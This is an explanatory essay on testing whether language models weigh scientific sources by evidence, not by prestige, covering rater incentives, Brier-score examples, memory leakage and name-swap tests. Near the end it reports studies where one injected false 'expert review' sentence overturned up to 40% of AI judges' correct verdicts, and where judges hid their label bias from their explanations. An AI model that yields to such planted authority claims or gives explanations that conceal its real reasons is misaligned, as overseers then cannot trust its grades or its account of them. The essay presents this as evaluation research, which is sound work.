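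OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in the February 2025 version and "Do not lie" under a separate category, user-level rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented that version as a commitment to users' "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create". That freedom is compatible with calibration as long as a model exploring a fringe theory with a user still gives an honest probability when asked.

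In 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the core of the Model Spec as a "Chain of Command", which determines which instructions apply when OpenAI's, developers' and users' instructions conflict. This matters for sources because a developer can tell a model whom to trust, as Collins and colleagues did with the viXra papers. A company that told its chatbot to treat every NASA document as authoritative could get milder versions of the errors that followed their instruction.

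A principle affects a model only if training turns it into examples or rewards. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to create training data and rank responses. If the person or model ranking the responses gives too much weight to famous names, the model being trained can learn that bias even if the constitution forbids it.

### What raters can see

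In a common form of training, human raters compare two answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Raters usually can't check the science, and they judge the answers before anyone knows whether the claim is true, so they may reward whatever looks like knowledge, including a confident tone and a reference to *Nature*.

Even raters who usually recognise good answers can create a bad incentive. Suppose they compare a confident "yes" with a hedged answer, and prefer the "yes" 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false. A model trained to win these comparisons would do best to answer "yes" to any claim with more than a 25% chance of being true. Under a proper scoring rule, it would do best to state that probability.

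Some evidence suggests that training of this general kind has this effect. Igoe and colleagues cite earlier research in which alignment training tended to leave models overconfident about their own answers. Their own finding that the commercial models gave probabilities that were too low doesn't contradict this, because a model can be overconfident that its answer is right while underestimating the probability that a drug affects a gene.

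The evidence on famous names is less direct. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, a Nobel laureate's name swayed even expert reviewers. Raters with less expertise and only a few minutes for each answer are unlikely to be more resistant, but the experiment didn't test them.

Developers could use a remedy from that research and hide institutions' names from some raters, who would judge only how well an answer explains the evidence. Other raters would need the names and the original documents to check whether NASA endorsed a result or merely employed its author. Neither group can tell whether a new claim will hold up, so developers would also have to save the answers and score their probabilities once the outcome was known. The wait would have been a few weeks for LK-99 and about two years for Dias's first superconductor claim.

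## Testing for calibration without rewarding deference or blanket doubt

A developer who has trained a model to weigh sources can't confirm that it does so by testing it only on notorious failures, such as the EmDrive, the warp bubble, Dias's two superconductors and LK-99. This test is the easiest to build, but every claim on the list is false. A model that assigned each claim a 5% probability of being true, without even reading it, would get a Brier score of 0.05² = 0.0025, which is nearly perfect.

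### Four models and 240 claims

A fairer test set includes true claims and splits them evenly between famous and unknown sources. Suppose it has 240 surprising claims, half with a famous name attached, and 20% of each half are true. A famous name then doesn't help predict whether a claim is true, but strong evidence does. In each half, a quarter of the claims have strong evidence, and 70% of those are true, compared with 1 in 30 of the rest.

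The test compares four models. The deferrer assigns a probability of 80% to every claim that carries a prestigious institutional name and 10% to every other claim. The blanket doubter always assigns 5%, and the base-rate forecaster always assigns 20%. The evidence reader ignores the names and assigns 70% when the evidence is strong and 1 in 30 when it isn't.

| Model | Arithmetic for the full set | All 240 claims | The 192 false claims only |
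|---|---|---|---|
| Deferrer | Branded: 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.52. Others: 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.17. Average of the two | 0.345 | 0.325 |
| Blanket doubter | 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² | 0.1825 | 0.0025 |
| Base-rate forecaster | 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Evidence reader | Strong: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Others: 1/30 × (29/30)² + 29/30 × (1/30)² = 0.0322. Total: 0.25 × 0.21 + 0.75 × 0.0322 | 0.077 | 0.047 |

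When only the false claims are scored, the doubter ranks first and the evidence reader third, with a score almost 19 times the doubter's. The evidence reader gave 70% to 18 claims that had strong evidence but turned out to be false, which any calibrated model will sometimes do. A developer who compared the four models only on failed claims would pick the doubter over the evidence reader, which is the best of the four.

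*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that a proper scoring rule encourages honest probabilities only if the tester doesn't select cases by their outcome. In a simulation, the researchers compared the best possible forecast with one that was deliberately 2.5 standard deviations too high. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecast and 6.96 for the bad one. When they kept only the highest 5% of outcomes, the bad forecast had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. Similarly, a model tested only on debunked claims does well by always predicting failure.

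*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that reporting separate averages for true and false claims causes a milder version of the same problem. The evidence reader is perfectly calibrated, but its average of 62% on the true claims makes it look too cautious. Grouping claims by the probability the model stated is the safe way to check calibration. Of the 60 claims that the evidence reader put at 70%, 42 are true, which is also 70%.

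The share of true claims also affects the results. If only 5% of the set were true, the blanket doubter would be perfectly calibrated, and only its failure to distinguish true claims from false ones would show its flaw. A set with many true claims makes reasonable caution look like underconfidence, as Igoe and colleagues' biology benchmark did. Testers can reduce this problem by telling every model what share of the claims is true.

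### What researchers have tried

No published test has all the features this comparison requires. Researchers have tried several of them separately, mostly on subjects other than fringe science.

| Feature | Error it would expose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Source and evidence quality vary independently | Deference | Tried with fictional sources |
| Set includes prestigious claims that held up and obscure ones that proved right | Blanket doubt | Proposal |
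| Evidence stops before the outcome, with checks for memory | Remembering instead of judging | Tried in forecasting, economics and medicine |
| Sources change while the evidence stays the same | Too much or too little trust in a name | Tried on trivia, fact-checking and comparisons of answers |
| Matched cases where changing sides is and isn't warranted | Stubbornness and gullibility | Proposal |
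| Check of written answers for unacknowledged conflicts | Overconfidence | Tried on general questions |
| Check of written answers against the strongest claim the evidence supports | Deference and blanket doubt | Proposal |
| All of these together, on real claims with institutional names | All of the above | Proposal |

### Crossing names with evidence

The test set needs claims with strong and weak evidence from both famous and unknown sources, with true and false claims in each of the four groups. Superconductivity in hydrogen sulphide was a well-supported claim from a famous institution, and it held up. BICEP2's claim to have detected primordial gravitational waves was also well supported and came from famous institutions, but it did not hold up. The EmDrive and LK-99 claims both had weak evidence, but only the EmDrive had a famous name attached.

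Obscure claims that proved right are the hardest to find, because success tends to make them famous. Continental drift would be a poor test because models' training data includes how it turned out. Ordinary papers from little-known laboratories would be more useful, provided other teams later replicated the results. As in the proposed study of publicised claims, testers should list the claims in advance and hide the institutions' names from the specialists who rate the evidence.

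With this balance, any weight a model gives to names will worsen its score. The evidence reader's score would rise from 0.077 to 0.080 if it added 4 decibans for a famous name, to 0.104 if it added 10, and to 0.29 if it added 20. The test therefore exposes heavy deference and barely penalises the small bonus that a famous name may deserve. To distinguish that small bonus from none at all, a tester would need the slope measure, with many more claims.

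Zhang and colleagues have already tried a crossed design on their fictional observers. They combined good and bad track records, high- and low-quality evidence, and shared and separate observations in all eight possible ways. They lowered a report's quality by hiding part of the identifier of the thing observed, so that the report might concern something else. Lowering quality changed no model's choices by more than about 15 percentage points on average, and it changed GPT-6 Sol's by only 5, although that model responded perfectly to track records. The models may have neglected quality, or the difference in quality may have been too slight to matter. Specialists' blind ratings would help to distinguish these explanations.

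Many of those scenarios also had no right answer, so the researchers could measure only how choices changed. Measuring calibration requires known outcomes, and small groups of claims give only a rough estimate of it. If 21 of the 30 claims in a group are true, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. A set of 240 claims is enough to distinguish the four models in the example, but not to show that a model is well calibrated in every group.

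### Stopping the clock

Each claim should come with a fixed packet of documents from before anyone knew the outcome. For Dias's first superconductor claim, the packet would contain the *Nature* paper and other reports from October 2020, but not the later retraction. The model shouldn't search the web itself, even with a date limit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-restricted search that returned an article on how the US Electoral College works. The article was relevant only because of the events of 6 January 2021, so its presence in the results hinted at them.

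The model's own memory is a bigger problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from a forecasting site and told them to use only what people knew before 2023. Some questions had resolved before the models' training data ended, and others afterwards. The models did much better on the earlier questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of the gap.

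Harder questions can't explain the whole gap. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions from after both models' training, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. The problem also didn't show in the models' written reasoning. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events, yet they had larger gaps than the others.

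The instruction removed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, a difference Li and colleagues attribute to heavier news coverage. If they are right, memory will distort a test of institutional names, because claims with famous names get the most coverage and models will remember their outcomes best. A model that gives Dias's superconductor claim a 5% chance of being true because it remembers the retraction would get credit for resisting *Nature*'s prestige.

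Even a faint memory of the true answer can improve a model's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculate that a model that moves halfway from the forecast it would make without memory to the true answer gets three quarters of the benefit of full memory. For example, a model that would give a true claim a 20% probability without memory receives a penalty of 0.64. If a vague memory raises its answer to 60%, the penalty falls to 0.16.

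Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's scores from before and after the end of its training data, a common test for memory, can't establish whether the model remembered the answers. Four of five leading models did better on older questions even when every question had resolved after their training, so none could have remembered the answers. Models know more about the background to events close to their training period. A sudden change in scores at the cutoff is better evidence of memory. Testers can also compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the outcomes were known.

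Another check is to withhold the evidence and see how well the model does. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that a model for reading clinical trials did badly when the researchers replaced the article with empty text. It also cites research in which leading models, given only the titles of 250 cancer trials, got 79% to 88% of answers right. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 58%. A model that fails without the article needs the text, but it may still have seen the answers in training.

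A high score from titles doesn't prove memorization, because a title can contain real clues. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that read central banks' statements, gives models only a date and asks what happened next. Models whose training data couldn't have included the outcomes didn't score 50%, so other models' scores should be compared with theirs rather than with the 50% expected by chance.

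*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks a model's stated reasons into separate claims and looks up when each became known. This can catch an answer that mentions a retraction two years before it happened, but not one that relies on a memory the model never mentions.

The surest way to prevent a model from relying on known outcomes is to test it on claims announced after its training ended, save its answers and wait for the results. In the meantime, developers could use older claims, dropping those that models can identify from the title and date. For claims with a long history, such as the EmDrive, testers could also provide the evidence from 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021 in separate conversations. If a model gives the same detailed explanation in all four, it is probably using training data about how the claim turned out.

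### Changing only the name

Testers can swap the institutional name on a claim without knowing whether the claim turned out to be true, so they can run this test on far more claims than they can score for calibration. They still have to put the name on both good and bad evidence.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested models that choose the better of two answers, including eight "typed decision models", which return probabilities instead of text. A typical typed decision model picked the better answer 66% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 81% when the researchers added a made-up citation to the worse answer, and fell to 41% when they added one to the better answer. The model was avoiding citations, and a test with citations only on the worse answers would have made this look like good judgement. Similarly, a test in which every NASA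 claim is false can't distinguish a model that evaluates the evidence from one that marks claims down because they carry NASA's name.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) presented each trivia question with no source, with a "verified source" endorsing the right answer, and with the same source endorsing a wrong one. In seven of eight models, the wrong endorsement overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right without it. It usually had a larger effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. A test of institutional names should therefore put "NASA" in a retrieved document in some cases and in the user's message in others. Kumar and Chopra also let the models answer in their own words, because multiple-choice questions may reveal to a model that it is taking a test.

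Some answers change even when the prompt stays the same, so testers should send each prompt twice and subtract the share of answers that differ between the two copies. Lukassen and colleagues do this and also add an irrelevant note to see whether any extra sentence has the same effect. In several of their tests, verdict changes were about as common as probability shifts of more than 10 percentage points that left the verdict unchanged. They also found that the better-calibrated models were no less biased, so a good Brier score can't replace the swap.

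For real scientific claims, the swap should also vary the institution's role, from employer to endorser, which nobody has tried yet.

Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposes a related test for models given conflicting sources. Testers would ask the same question with a genuine update, a plausible false update, or too little evidence to decide. Annotators would mark in advance whether the model should change its answer, and testers would vary the source's authority independently of its persuasiveness.

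TrustSwap counts every changed verdict as an error. Huang proposes a design that would count only unwarranted changes, but has not run it. Testers could subtract the rate of unwarranted changes from the rate of warranted ones. A model that always accepts the latest document and a model that never changes its verdict would then both score zero, because each model's two rates would be equal.

### Reading the answer as well as the number

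A model that gives the EmDrive a one-in-a-million chance of working when asked for a number may still write three admiring paragraphs about NASA's breakthrough. Users mostly read the prose. The gap between what models say and what they do when recommending papers is a reason to check both the number and the prose.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an answer acknowledges conflicting evidence. It uses a language model to split the answer into separate claims, then label whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. A document that supports part of a claim counts as support. Lower is better on both of its scores. The first is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict, and the second is the average share of contradicting documents among those that support or contradict a claim.

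On 2,293 examples, the labelling tool correctly detected the presence or absence of a conflict 93% of the time, and more than half of a sample of its apparent errors were due to mistakes in the original labels. Asking models to hedge barely changed their reports' scores. Telling models about the conflicts and letting them answer again raised accuracy on a set of common misconceptions by up to 4 points.

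The most important limitation here is that every document counts equally. Suppose a search about the EmDrive in late 2021 returns the NASA paper, ten news stories based on it, and the Dresden paper. Eleven documents support the claim "the EmDrive produces thrust" and one contradicts it, so its second score is 1/12, or 0.08. The correct claim, "the EmDrive produces no thrust", gets a much worse 11/12, or 0.92. The sentence "a NASA team reported thrust, but a Dresden team traced it to heat" can score a perfect 0, because every document supports part of it. Adding the conclusion that the drive doesn't work would raise the score.

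Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the tool ignores reliability. In a small trial, they had a model rate each document's trustworthiness first, but this raised accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%. After removing copies of the same story, a tester could use the tool to check whether an answer mentions the disagreement, but shouldn't use it to grade the answer's conclusion.

A rubric based on *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) could do that. Li proposes that every scientific output state both the claim its evidence supports and the stronger claim it doesn't support. For the warp bubble, the evidence supports the claim that a calculated energy pattern resembles the one a warp drive would need, but not the claim that somebody has made a warp bubble. Specialists could write such a pair for each packet, and graders would check that the answer states the first claim and doesn't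 assert the second. A model that defers to prestigious names would usually fail the second check, while a blanket doubter that denied there was any such calculation would fail the first. Li doesn't test the framework, so researchers would still have to find out whether graders can apply the pairs consistently.

Software might also rate the evidence. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that checks a paper's citations and has an experimental score for the quality of its argument. The program matched 30 of the 38 rankings that Samsonau expected among 20 papers. As expected, it scored LIGO's discovery of gravitational waves (0.570) above LK-99 (0.281).

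The details are less reassuring. LK-99 scored higher than LIGO for specific, testable claims and for how severely the paper tested them. It ended up lower mainly because the program penalised it for making bold claims without acknowledging limitations and gave it zero for connecting different fields. A known flaw set that last measure to zero for 8 of the 20 papers. RECOVERY, a large randomised trial of COVID-19 treatments, scored 0.278, just below LK-99. A 2010 economics paper by Reinhart and Rogoff, known for its spreadsheet error, came second overall. Samsonau also chose the rankings and used them to adjust the program, so 30 out of 38 is not an independent result.

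The program's check for retracted references could help testers assemble their packets. Its list of expected rankings is also useful, because specialists who can't agree on a probability may still agree on which of two claims has better support.

### When nobody knows the answer yet

A test set of only settled claims leaves out many of the questions people ask, and it can be skewed. Laboratories disproved LK-99 in weeks, but a separate team confirmed the hydrogen sulphide claim only after four years. If testers collected recent claims and kept only those with a verdict, they would get too many quick failures. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using only questions for which the tester could by now have confirmed any of the possible answers.

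Testers can apply this to open claims by asking whether an event will happen by a set date. For the 298 K hydride from Jilin, they could ask whether a laboratory with no Jilin authors will report zero resistance above 290 K in the same compound by the end of 2028. They have to define in advance what counts as a successful replication, since the replication rate in the DARPA project depended heavily on that definition.

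The probability that a claim will be confirmed by a deadline differs from the probability that it's true. If the hydride has a 79% chance of being a room-temperature superconductor, and a true result has a 50% chance of being confirmed by the deadline, the claim has about a 40% chance of being confirmed by then. Testers should ask for both probabilities but score only the one for confirmation.

A second score could compare the model's probabilities with those of a panel of specialists who read the packet without the institutions' names. If the panel's probability is 79% and the model's is 60%, the squared difference is 0.036. This score should appear separately from scores based on outcomes because it measures agreement with expert opinion. A panel of geologists in 1930 would have given continental drift a very low probability, and a model that agreed with them would have scored perfectly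 even though continents do move.

Some fringe claims may never get a decisive test, because no researchers want to spend years testing, for example, another reactionless drive. Testers can reasonably count such a claim as false because it contradicts known physics, as long as they record that no experiment settled it. They should also ask for odds, because the Brier score is nearly the same for probabilities of 1% and one in a million.

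### Graders with the same bias

Testers will probably use language models to grade thousands of answers, and appeals to authority can sway these graders too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task and that could run code and inspect files. The researchers added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judges had otherwise got right.

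Gathering evidence didn't stop the judges from deferring. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then sided with the supposed expert. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

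A grader's explanation is unlikely to reveal a bias towards prestigious sources. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that model judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and rated answers labelled as coming from language models or unknown sources lowest. The judges almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations.

A bias like this could reverse the result of a test. Say a model that weighs the evidence gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a model that defers to prestigious names gets 70 right. If the grader wrongly passes 40% of the second model's 30 wrong answers because they cite NASA, that model's score rises to 82. The opposite bias is possible too. Lukassen's team found that several current language models also judge a better answer less favourably when it has a made-up citation, and a grader that does this could favour blanket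 doubt. The citations were fake and some were implausible, so it isn't clear whether the models would treat real ones the same way.

An answer key helps only if the grader follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaces the official answer with one that conflicts with the judge model's beliefs, and reports grading failures caused by the judge's own knowledge. A grader that learned about Dias's superconductor from 2020 headlines might mark a correct "no" as wrong, even if the key lists "no" as the answer.

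Testers should therefore run a label swap on the grader before using it. They can give it the same answer twice, changing only the name from "NASA" to an unknown laboratory. They should do this with both good and bad answers, and grade everything twice to measure how much the grades vary by chance. Asking the grader narrow questions, such as whether the answer says that NASA endorsed the drive, should help. These questions need careful wording, because Brown's team found that telling a judge a fault was present swayed it far more than asking it to check for one.

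Like human raters, the grader should see institutional names only when the question is about them. Specialists should also mark a sample of the answers with the names removed.
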